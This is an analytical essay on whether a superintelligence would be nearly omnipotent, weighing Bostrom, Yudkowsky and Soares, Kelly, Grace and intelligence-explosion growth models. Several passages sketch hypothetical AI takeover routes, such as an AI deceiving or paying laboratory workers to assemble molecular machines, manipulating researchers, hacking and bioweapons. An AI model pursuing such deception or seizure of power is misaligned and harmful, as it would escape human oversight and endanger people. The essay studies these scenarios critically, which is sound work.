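# Would a superintelligence be nearly omnipotent? The capabilities the claim requires and the evidence for each

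## What does it mean to call a superintelligence nearly omnipotent?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, at almost every cognitive task. Computer scientists since Alan Turing have expected machines to overtake human intelligence eventually, and much of the writing about this concerns what could go wrong. A superintelligence whose goals conflict with human ones might kill everyone or permanently take control of the world. Critics often reply that such warnings depend on the undefended assumption that a clever enough machine could do practically anything.

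The modern form of the dispute goes back to 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Until then, as Brundage (2015) noted, writing on the long-term risks of AI had appeared mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books. Bostrom used the word "superintelligence" for a mind that thinks far better than people do in nearly every field they care about. This definition describes how well such a mind thinks and leaves open how much it could do.

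Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is about as capable as one person across most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is far more capable, but definitions differ on how much more. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, sets a demanding standard. A superintelligence must reliably outperform, on virtually any task, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must finish in roughly a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that means doing 200,000 years of human work in about one year. The hypothetical experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them, and no machine could pass the test. Programs such as AlphaFold, which is superhuman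 at predicting the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because they excel in only one domain.

This standard is high, but it only requires a machine to do better than the experts. If experts make almost no progress on a problem in ten years, a machine could meet the standard and still make very little.

### Four claims of different strength

People who argue about whether a superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent often mean different things by it. They make at least four distinct claims, and evidence for a weak claim gives little support to a strong one.

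The most extreme version of the claim is that a superintelligence could do the logically impossible, such as name the largest prime number, which does not exist. Thomas Aquinas held that God can do everything possible, and that a square circle is no exception because a contradiction does not describe a possible thing. Descartes disagreed and held that logic does not bind God. No one in the AI debate seems to take Descartes's position about superintelligence. The extreme claim matters here mainly because it is easy to refute, and people can mistake that refutation for a refutation of a more modest claim.

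Near-omnipotence is the ability to bring about almost any physically possible outcome, soon and despite opposition. It resembles Aquinas's notion of omnipotence, but is limited by the laws of physics rather than the laws of logic. The definition includes "soon" because human civilisation might otherwise qualify, given enough millennia, and "despite opposition" because a machine might otherwise qualify if all governments granted its every request.

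Tim Urban's 2015 essay for the blog Wait But Why, which brought Bostrom's ideas to a popular audience, contains a story that shows what the full claim would look like. A fifteen-person startup builds a machine that writes marketing notes by hand, with the goal of writing as many as it can. The engineers connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later, everyone on Earth dies within a day, and within a year the machine's nanoassemblers (microscopic devices that build things atom by atom) have covered the planet in stacks of notes. The machine then starts building space probes. Nobody in the story manages to resist it, and no known law of physics obviously forbids any of these events.

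A decisive advantage is less than near-omnipotence, since it requires only enough power to overcome all opponents together. An AI that could disable every army on Earth and stay in charge afterwards would have one, even if it had no idea how to cure cancer or convert a planet into manufactured goods. Holden Karnofsky argues for roughly this claim in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*. He lists the extraordinary abilities that people usually invoke, such as hacking into software across the world or designing cheap weapons that overpower militaries, then adds that the danger does not rely on "cognitive superpowers". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, treats the possibility of an AI able to overpower humanity as one of many challenges that fast AI progress would bring, so a great deal could change without any such takeover.

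The weakest claim is that AI will transform the economy and science. Genewein and colleagues cite the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and an AI-constructed proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in a finite time. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, even if the best systems stopped getting smarter tomorrow. Someone can accept all of this without accepting any claim about armies or nanoassemblers.

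### Who makes the claim

Near-omnipotence in its full sense is easiest to find in popular writing. Urban states that a superintelligence "would likely be able to solve every problem in humanity", and works through climate change, disease, hunger and finally death. His argument about ageing is typical. He reasons that the body is a collection of atoms and that a superintelligence could presumably rearrange atoms with ease, so it is not absurd to imagine a 90-year-old walking out of a machine young again. This assumes that a superintelligence could do what physics allows, which is the point in dispute.

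Urban supports it with an analogy. A chimpanzee cannot build a skyscraper, or even grasp that somebody built one. A machine slightly above humans on the same staircase of intelligence would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a chimpanzee's, and a superintelligence might be vastly higher. Urban concludes that we cannot know what a superintelligence would do, and also that it is "almost impossible for us to overestimate" what could happen if things went well. The first conclusion undermines the second, because if nobody can know what a superintelligence could do, then nobody can know that its abilities are nearly unlimited, even if nobody can name a limit.

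The essay also quotes two authorities more serious than Urban. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence "could not either solve or at least help us solve". The phrase "at least help us solve" weakens the claim considerably, and the list of benefits that follows assumes that the superintelligence already has advanced nanotechnology, which removes much of the physical difficulty in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, goes further. He claims that no problem is hard in itself and that a substantial increase in intelligence makes all problems "obvious". This is about as bold as a claim about problem-solving can be, but it covers only problem-solving.

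Some popular writing is less cautious than the research. Eric Brown, in an article for the website HighExistence, calls superintelligence "A God, omniscient and omnipotent".

*The tyranny of the god scenario* (Wulfsohn, 2018), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, describes how the idea can affect a reader. Wulfsohn, who first encountered superintelligence through Urban's essay, defines the "god scenario" as the sudden arrival, within a few decades, of a machine that wields complete power over humanity. He would have put its probability well below 50%, yet it dominated his thinking. Slower progress, or humans keeping control of their invention, felt unreal to him, and he came to see a funny video of a dog barking at its reflection as a grim picture of humanity's future. The scenario's hold on him weakened when he researched AI safety as an international problem, which forced him to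 think about other scenarios in detail. He says he has no basis for concluding that the scenario has led the AI safety community into bad decisions. One commenter replied that most people who worked on existential risk from AI did not believe the extreme version, that those who did were mostly associated with MIRI, and that people on the outskirts of the field did not realise this. An online comment from 2018 is weak evidence, though it fits the pattern above.

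Researchers who reject the claim tend to describe it as an unstated assumption. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) write that people often implicitly assume the power of a superintelligence to be "practically unbounded", but they name nobody who says so. They define superintelligence broadly, allowing any level of cognitive ability within the laws of physics, so that any limit they find also applies to less capable machines. They argue that even unlimited cognitive ability would not bring unlimited skill in dealing with the world.

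Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, accuses them of assuming that greater intelligence and speed "translate directly into omnipotent control". *Book Review*, an admiring review, similarly sums up the opening chapters, half joking, as "Intelligence Lets You Do All The Things". But the conclusion in the book's title requires only a machine that can defeat humanity, which is a decisive advantage and less than omnipotent control. Lawfare's reviewer makes the more relevant criticism that the book leaves three questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity.

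Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, traces the attribution of omnipotence to Bostrom. But Uyar cites only Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence would quickly become extremely good at technology, social skills and manipulation, which does not imply omnipotence. Uyar does not believe a superintelligence would be omnipotent either, and calls unlimited power "a trait it cannot possess", but worries that people will treat it as infallible anyway, much as they don't double-check a pocket calculator.

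Genewein and colleagues, who expect superintelligence and work at a company trying to build very advanced AI, give the clearest denial: "ASI [artificial superintelligence] is neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Part of their reason is that physics and the theory of computation limit any machine. This doesn't count against near-omnipotence, which already allows for those limits. More relevantly, they say it is not certain that even an AI far beyond human level could cure ageing, reshape matter at will with nanobots, upload human brains or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state. Several of these feats are on Urban's list, and Genewein and colleagues do not call any of them impossible.

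Near-omnipotence seems to be mostly a claim that popularisers make and critics attribute to others, while the researchers quoted here claim less. That isn't reason enough to dismiss the idea. Wulfsohn would have disowned the god scenario if asked for a probability, but it still shaped what he thought about.

### Intelligence and power

Yudkowsky's remark about hard problems concerns intelligence, while Urban's about old age concerns power. Intelligence, in the ordinary sense, is the ability to solve problems, and power is the ability to change the world. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* separates the two with the example of an agent that loses its legs. The agent can achieve far fewer of its goals in most environments, but it would be odd to call it less intelligent.

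In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares instead define intelligence by the work it does, which is predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome. They compare this to how we define an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both are engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. Likewise, anything that predicts and steers is intelligent, however it works inside. The chess program Stockfish steers in this sense when it directs a game towards checkmate.

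Reason's reviewer objects that this merges understanding with acting and so builds the conclusion into the premise. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without clearing the traffic. Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer, which is that good prediction itself takes steering: a physicist has to plan experiments, and to change the plan on discovering that the apparatus needs stronger magnets. The reviewer's rejoinder is that a weather model able to run experiments would forecast better and still not control the weather. That seems right. It does not make the definition illegitimate, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no problem with people who define the word differently. The trouble starts when the definition enters an argument like this one:

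1. Intelligence is the ability to steer the world.
2. A superintelligence has vastly more intelligence than all of humanity.
3. Therefore a superintelligence can steer the world vastly better than all of humanity.

If "intelligence" means the same thing in step 2 as in step 1, then step 2 is already the claim that the machine outmatches humanity in the world at large, which mathematical proofs and exam scores cannot establish. They do count as evidence for step 2 if it means only that the machine beats humans at cognitive tasks, but then step 3 does not follow.

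Success depends on resources as well as skill. The chess engine Stockfish beats any human when it has a full set of pieces. With only a king against a competent player who has a king and a queen, it loses, even though it chooses its moves just as well.

The formal measure from which Genewein and colleagues take their inspiration keeps skill and resources apart in much the same way. The Legg–Hutter score averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simple ones:

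Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the reward the agent π can expect to earn in the environment μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, and the sum runs over all environments. Each environment determines what the agent's actions can accomplish, so a high score means that the agent makes good use of whatever actions it has across an enormous range of environments. The score doesn't indicate which of those environments a real machine would be in.

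Intelligence can still bring power. Humans did not come to dominate chimpanzees by being stronger, and a player with few pieces can sometimes win more. A LessWrong commenter on Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out that people who cannot forecast the weather still find ways to handle whatever weather comes, and that even a machine that only answered questions could choose answers that led people to serve its ends. How much power intelligence brings, and how quickly, depends on conditions in the rest of the world, such as how easily people are persuaded, how well they have secured their computers, how long experiments take and who is resisting.

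## Which premises does the claim need, and how do they combine?

Writers on AI risk often pack the whole step from intelligence to power into one premise. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's outline of Bostrom's argument, the premise is that a superintelligence has the means to "bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control". That covers several abilities that need not come together, since a brilliant engineer can be a hopeless liar. For near-omnipotence, the one premise becomes seven:

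1. Speed of self-improvement. AI systems improve AI so fast that a superintelligence arrives before governments, companies and rival developers can respond, which probably means within months.
2. Headroom. In the skills that confer power, such as strategy and engineering, the best possible performance is far above the best human performance. Headroom at chess would not help.
3. Prediction. The machine can forecast how people, markets and physical systems will react to what it does, accurately enough for long plans to work.
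4. Persuasion. It can talk almost anyone into almost anything, including people who know what it is and distrust it.
5. Control of computers. It can take over or otherwise obtain enough of the world's computers to run itself on a vast scale, and can stop its opponents from switching them off.
6. Physical production. It can turn a design into working machines, drugs or weapons within weeks or months, even when nobody has built anything like them before.
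7. Victory over rivals. It can defeat all the people who resist it and any AIs that do, even if some of those AIs are nearly as capable.

Near-omnipotence needs nearly all of these premises. A machine that wins every war but takes thirty years to develop a drug cannot bring about most outcomes soon. A machine that is superb at engineering cannot bring them about despite opposition if its enemies keep bombing its factories. Fast self-improvement is the easiest premise to drop, because a machine that took forty years to build might still be nearly omnipotent once it existed. But forty years would give others time to build rival AIs and better defences, which would make it harder for the machine to win.

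### Bostrom's six superpowers

Intelligence scores are little help in judging what a superintelligence could do. If somebody established that a machine had an IQ of 6,455, Bostrom (2014) wrote in *Superintelligence*, we would still have no idea what it could accomplish. So he listed six tasks that matter for gaining power, and said that a system that excels at one of them has the corresponding superpower:

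- intelligence amplification, which means improving AI systems, itself included
- strategizing, or planning for distant goals against intelligent opponents
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research, including weapons and surveillance
- economic productivity, which brings in money to buy influence and hardware

The six superpowers are relative abilities. To have the technology research superpower, for instance, a machine must substantially exceed the combined research capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so at most one agent can have it at a time. Anyone who grants a machine all six superpowers has therefore already granted much of the premise about rivals.

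Bostrom argues that a machine does not need to start with all of these skills. If it is good enough at intelligence amplification, it can give itself the skills it lacks. A machine that excels at strategy could instead get human researchers to focus on making it smarter. A commenter in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, adds that a machine skilled at manipulation could recruit the researchers directly, and that one skilled at hacking or very productive at work could raise the money to pay them.

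Bostrom illustrates this process with a scenario from Yudkowsky. The AI works out how to design proteins that do specific jobs, and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make the proteins to order. It then gets someone to mix the delivered vials, by payment or deception. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. Bostrom points out that only the design work requires superhuman ability, since swindlers get gullible people to follow simple instructions every day. The plan therefore requires far less persuasive ability than premise 4 describes, but it depends heavily on premise 6. If molecular machines take years of failed experiments to get right, the mixture won't work.

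Modest abilities could be enough to achieve a great deal, given plenty of time and no opponents. Bostrom thinks a patient, united civilisation that was careful about existential risks could eventually colonise much of the reachable universe, even if it started with only today's technology. He suggests one could argue that humans already had enough ability for this in the Stone Age. If he is right, superhuman ability matters mainly for getting results soon and despite opposition.

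### The case made by Yudkowsky and Soares

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, identifies three explicit claims in the book: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. Only the first claim is about a superintelligence's power.

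In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares support that claim partly with a calculation about hardware. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if it took a thousand sequential transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a human and finish a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. It would also never need sleep, and could copy itself and pool what the copies learned. They offer the calculation as a guide to what is physically possible, not as a prediction of what fully simulating a neuron would take. The speedup applies only to thinking, so the machine would still have to wait for cells to grow in a dish.

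They think the machine might need strong superiority only "on one or two dimensions" to gain a decisive advantage, because groups of people have repeatedly used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate other groups. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors. But the Spaniards also had many local allies, and smallpox killed many of their opponents, so we cannot tell from this example how much technology and planning achieved by themselves.

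Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a superintelligence would win. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that they distinguish "hard calls" (predictions about a particular path) from "easy calls" (predictions about the outcome). For example, you can be sure that Stockfish will beat you without knowing which moves it will play. This is a fair point about forecasting, so refuting one takeover story does not refute the book. But the easy call about Stockfish assumes that both players start with equal pieces, and part of the dispute is over what humanity and a superintelligence would each start with.

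The Argument's critic accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill us and considers this the strongest part of the book. The critic finds the idea that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight the weakest part. Someone who agrees with both judgements would grant much of the case about power but doubt premise 1.

### Needing every premise or only one

Near-omnipotence needs nearly all seven premises to be true, while a decisive advantage may need only one or a few. The difference is large even when someone is equally unsure about every premise. Take prediction, persuasion, control of computers and physical production, and give each a 50% chance of being true. Suppose also that they are independent, so that learning whether one is true tells you nothing about the others. The chance that all four are true is

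0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%.

The chance that all four are false is also about 6%, so the chance that at least one is true is 94%. If each of the seven premises has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true is below 1%. At 90% each, it is 48%.

But the premises are not independent. Fast self-improvement would make most of the others more likely, because a machine that keeps getting smarter will probably get better at persuasion, hacking and engineering together. Suppose that fast self-improvement has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Each premise is still 50% likely overall, but the chance that all four are true is now

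0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.21.

The chance that all four are false is also 21%, so the chance that at least one is true drops to 79%. In the extreme case, the four premises are either all true or all false, and both figures are 50%.

| How the four premises are related | All four true | At least two true | At least one true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6% | 69% | 94% |
| More likely with fast self-improvement | 21% | 58% | 79% |
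| All true or all false together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The probabilities are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact values. If the premises tend to be true together, near-omnipotence is more likely, but a machine is less likely to have at least one of the abilities. Evidence about self-improvement also has a proportionally larger effect on the chance of near-omnipotence than on the chance of having at least one ability. If we learned that fast self-improvement would not happen, the chance of all four premises would fall from 21% to about 0.2%, while the chance of at least one would fall from 79% to 59%.

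Victory over rivals is harder to fit into this scheme. Bostrom expects a fast or medium takeoff to leave one project so far ahead that it has no serious competitors. But competing AIs might be able to improve quickly by the same means, and then fast self-improvement would produce several powerful machines that obstruct each other.

The right-hand column of the table matters only if one ability is enough on its own, which is doubtful for some of them. Excellent forecasts are no use to a machine that cannot act on them, and a machine that controlled every computer would still need people to run the power stations. On the other hand, the seven premises describe more ability than a decisive advantage requires. For example, a machine's plan might only require it to fool one laboratory technician, which takes far less ability than premise 4 describes.

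In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) grants that one can simplify by assuming that a superintelligence "may get basically omnipotent". But he thinks it is probably a mistake to study only that case, because an AI might have just the abilities it needs to take over the world and be unimpressive at everything else. He concentrates on three candidates for such abilities, which are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How good the AI would have to be at them depends on the defences it faces. An ability to make pathogens that would be devastating today might be manageable in a world with much better defences against biological weapons.

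### Kelly's five assumptions

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, thinks the case fails much earlier. Kelly (2017), in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, lists five assumptions that he says have no evidence behind them:

1. AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate.
2. We will make AIs into general-purpose intelligences like our own.
3. We can make human intelligence in silicon.
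4. Intelligence can expand without limit.
5. An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

Near-omnipotence does not require all of these. Kelly argues that a mind in silicon would think differently from a human one, but such a mind could still design weapons. Intelligence also does not have to be unlimited, as long as the limit is far above human level. But Kelly also asks what evidence we have that humans are not already near the maximum, and that question does challenge premise 2.

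His argument against general-purpose AI has held up poorly. He argued that a machine built to do everything could not match specialised machines at each task, because engineering always involves trade-offs. By 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), AI systems were drafting legal briefs, solving advanced mathematics problems and diagnosing medical conditions at expert level. The same general-purpose model could often do all three.

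Kelly's best-known objection is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a machine could exceed humans on every relevant dimension. He added that the case against Kelly does not depend on this, because chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, yet this has given them no say in what humans do to their forests. Sotala similarly argues that an AI has to be superhuman only at the things that make it dangerous.

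These replies support a decisive advantage better than they support near-omnipotence, which requires superiority on many dimensions at once. If Kelly is right that mental abilities vary separately, the premises are closer to independent, which makes near-omnipotence less likely but raises the chance that some machine will be overwhelmingly good at one or more dangerous things.

Kelly's fifth point seems to me the strongest of his objections, so it deserves its own name, and he supplies one.

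Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that reading alone will not reveal how a cell ages. He applies the same argument to AI research, which also needs experiments and trial and error, so it counts against fast self-improvement as well as fast physical production. He concedes that AI would significantly accelerate discovery and that he could be wrong about all five points.

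### Grace's objection

Katja Grace of AI Impacts takes the risk more seriously than Kelly does, but argues that people have not justified the step from intelligence to power. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge that other people accumulated and from a society that coordinates well, so we should not expect a machine somewhat smarter than any human to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project still took a hundred thousand people several years, even with a genius like John von Neumann working on it.

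Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, raises a related objection to Bostrom's claim that more intelligence brings much more power. Bostrom infers this from the small increase in brainpower that separated humans from other apes, but a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. A superintelligence might be much cleverer than humans without controlling them, just as elephants are much cleverer than mice but don't control them.

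Among humans, too, intelligence seems to be only one advantage among many. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a modest advantage. She doubts that humans are too alike for such comparisons to be informative, because in chess the gap between the best and worst human players is about 2,000 rating points, while the gap between amateur and random play may be from 400 to 2,800. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI might start with none of them.

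Much of this objection concerns machines only somewhat smarter than a person. A superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues define it, would outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts, so comparing it with one genius on the Manhattan Project understates its ability. Grace says that AIs with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over the world, but that AIs slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably could not. She also guesses that AI would be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. Her remaining objection is that nobody has shown how much AI labour there will be, how much of it will go towards seizing power, or how quickly the total will grow.

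The Argument's critic gives a more intuitive reply, comparing human plans to contain a superintelligence to a group of five-year-olds planning a cookie raid. Small children cannot outwit their parents because they do not know which clues will give them away. The analogy makes it plausible that a superintelligence would outwit us. But parents also own the house, control the money and can pick the children up, and an AI would have to acquire these kinds of advantages from people who already have them.

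Developers are also unlikely to stop at machines that are only somewhat superhuman, so they may eventually build an AI that could overpower today's world. But Grace points out that people will have AI tools of their own by then, so the AI would have to overpower humanity equipped with the best tools available at the time. Whether it could depends on how fast its abilities grow compared with everyone else's.

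## How fast would an AI have to improve itself, and could it?

The first of the seven premises requires a very large gain to arrive before developers, governments or rivals can respond. As a rough illustration, suppose the second-best project is six months behind the leader and AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months. The leader's software is then twice as efficient as the rival's, which gives the leader little more than a commercial advantage. If the leader's progress becomes ten times as fast, it makes five years of progress at the old pace in six months. That is ten doublings, which puts the leader ahead by a factor of about a thousand. The rival may later speed up in the same way, but that might be too late. A thousandfold gain within a year is therefore a reasonable test of the premise, though the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A slower gain might be enough against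 a government that takes three years to pass a law.

A thousandfold gain is large even by recent standards. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold gain takes three years. Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The premise requires a jump of roughly that size in a third of the time, and probably more than one such jump.

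### Good's argument and Bostrom's ratio

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

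That was too confident. As the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the argument relies on repetition: the first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. Each could be better than the last without the series getting very far. If the first improvement were 10% and every later one added half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed 20%. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for any such process, including one that soon stalls or in which humans still do nearly all the work. An intelligence explosion is the special case that keeps accelerating until AI is far beyond human level.

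In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom turned the argument into a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While humans do the work, optimization power grows only as fast as companies can hire people and buy computers. Once the AI does most of the work, optimization power grows with the AI's ability, and progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasted months or years, so the premise requires only a moderate takeoff at the quicker end of that range.

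We have no direct way to measure the recalcitrance in this ratio, so we can only infer it from how much progress a given effort has produced.

### A growth model for software

Economists already had a model that does this. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain why a large increase in the number of researchers had not made economies grow faster, and several recent papers apply it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much cognitive work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let R be research effort. Then

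growth rate of A = c × R^a × A^(−b)

where c is a constant. The exponent a is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent b is above 0 because people tend to find the easy improvements first. If R stays constant, A^(−b) shrinks as the software improves, and progress slows down.

Now let AI do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

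growth rate of A ∝ A^a × A^(−b) = A^(a−b)

Researchers usually compare a and b with the ratio r = a/b, called the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, each gain speeds up the next one. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same percentage rate, and if r is below 1, it slows.

One reason to hold hardware fixed is that new chip factories take years to build, while a company can use better software almost immediately.

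Suppose, for example, that b = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, which is close to the current speed. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, which is a doubling every 7.6 months. They also cite a newer estimate by Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), of about six times each year, or a doubling every 4.6 months. In the model, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

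| r | The tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take | Progress is ten times as fast after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21 months | 121 months | never |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 60 months | never |
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 35 months | 42 months |
| 1.5 | 8 days | 20 months | 18 months |
| 1.9 | 16 hours | 13 months | 12 months |

Ten doublings make a factor of 1,024, so the third column shows how long a thousandfold gain would take. With an r of 1.2, progress accelerates but the gain still takes almost three years. Reaching it in one year would require an r of about 2. All the times in the table are proportional to the length of the first doubling, so if that took two months, even an r of 1.2 would bring a thousandfold gain in just under a year. Much of the debate is about whether r is above 1, which determines whether progress would accelerate. Near-omnipotence also depends on how far above 1 it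 is, and on how fast progress already is when AI takes over the research.

Taken literally, the model gives an absurd result at r = 1.2, where the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 46 months. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. The usual view is that the model describes part of the process and fails before growth becomes infinite, just as exponential growth describes bacteria only until they run out of food. Ord also shows that the infinity depends on the choice of formula. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A instead of a power of A, A eventually outgrows every exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time.

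A bigger problem is that A measures how much thinking the chips can do, not how good it is. Ord says the model really describes a "labour explosion". He considers it something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming smarter.

Labour may not be the limiting factor, though. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers on its existing chips, once AI matched human experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems. Genewein and colleagues' definition of a superintelligence requires about 200,000 years of expert work in one year, so the company would meet the requirement for quantity of work from the first day. If millions of AI researchers did not amount to a superintelligence, billions of the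 same kind might not either.

### Are the returns high enough?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback from better AI to more research could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Davidson, Eth, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reach a similar conclusion from newer numbers. They rely on Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

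The row for r = 1.5 in the table gives the same year and a half. But the rows for 1.2 and 1.9 give 42 months and 12 months, so the spread in the central estimates alone changes the length of the process by a factor of 3.5. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on data and assumptions that are "shakier than most people realize", and they want experiments to replace some of the guesswork.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes one of the fullest cases against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the hypothesis requires growth to keep accelerating through several orders of magnitude, and that its defenders have not supplied the strong evidence such an unusual claim needs. He also gives four reasons to expect a slowdown: good ideas get harder to find, research runs into bottlenecks, hardware approaches physical limits, and huge increases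 in computing power have often brought only modest improvements in what machines can do.

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. This doesn't imply that r was below 1, which would count against an explosion. If the density of chips doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which makes r about 5. For the US economy as a whole, the same kind of calculation puts r well below 1. Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity nearly everywhere they looked, but r can still be above or below 1, depending on how quickly productivity falls compared with how quickly the technology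 improves.

Estimates of r therefore already account for Thorstad's point about ideas. His point about sustained growth is harder to answer. Ho and Whitfill base their estimates on improvements that researchers have already made, and r could drop after three more doublings or after thirty. Genewein and colleagues, who cite Thorstad, agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption and expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape long before it reaches infinity. They add that nobody knows when this would happen, because AI has only just begun to automate AI research.

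Thorstad's observation about computing power also still holds. If each step in ability takes many times as much effective compute as the last, even very fast growth in A would produce a fairly ordinary series of steps. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether frontier abilities will grow linearly with time, exponentially, or somewhere in between.

### Experiments, data and waiting

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, but the simple model treats research as pure thinking, which is Kelly's "thinkism" in mathematical form. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do, which suggests that better software can improve models a lot without more hardware. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

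One common formula for combining the two inputs, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes software progress proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

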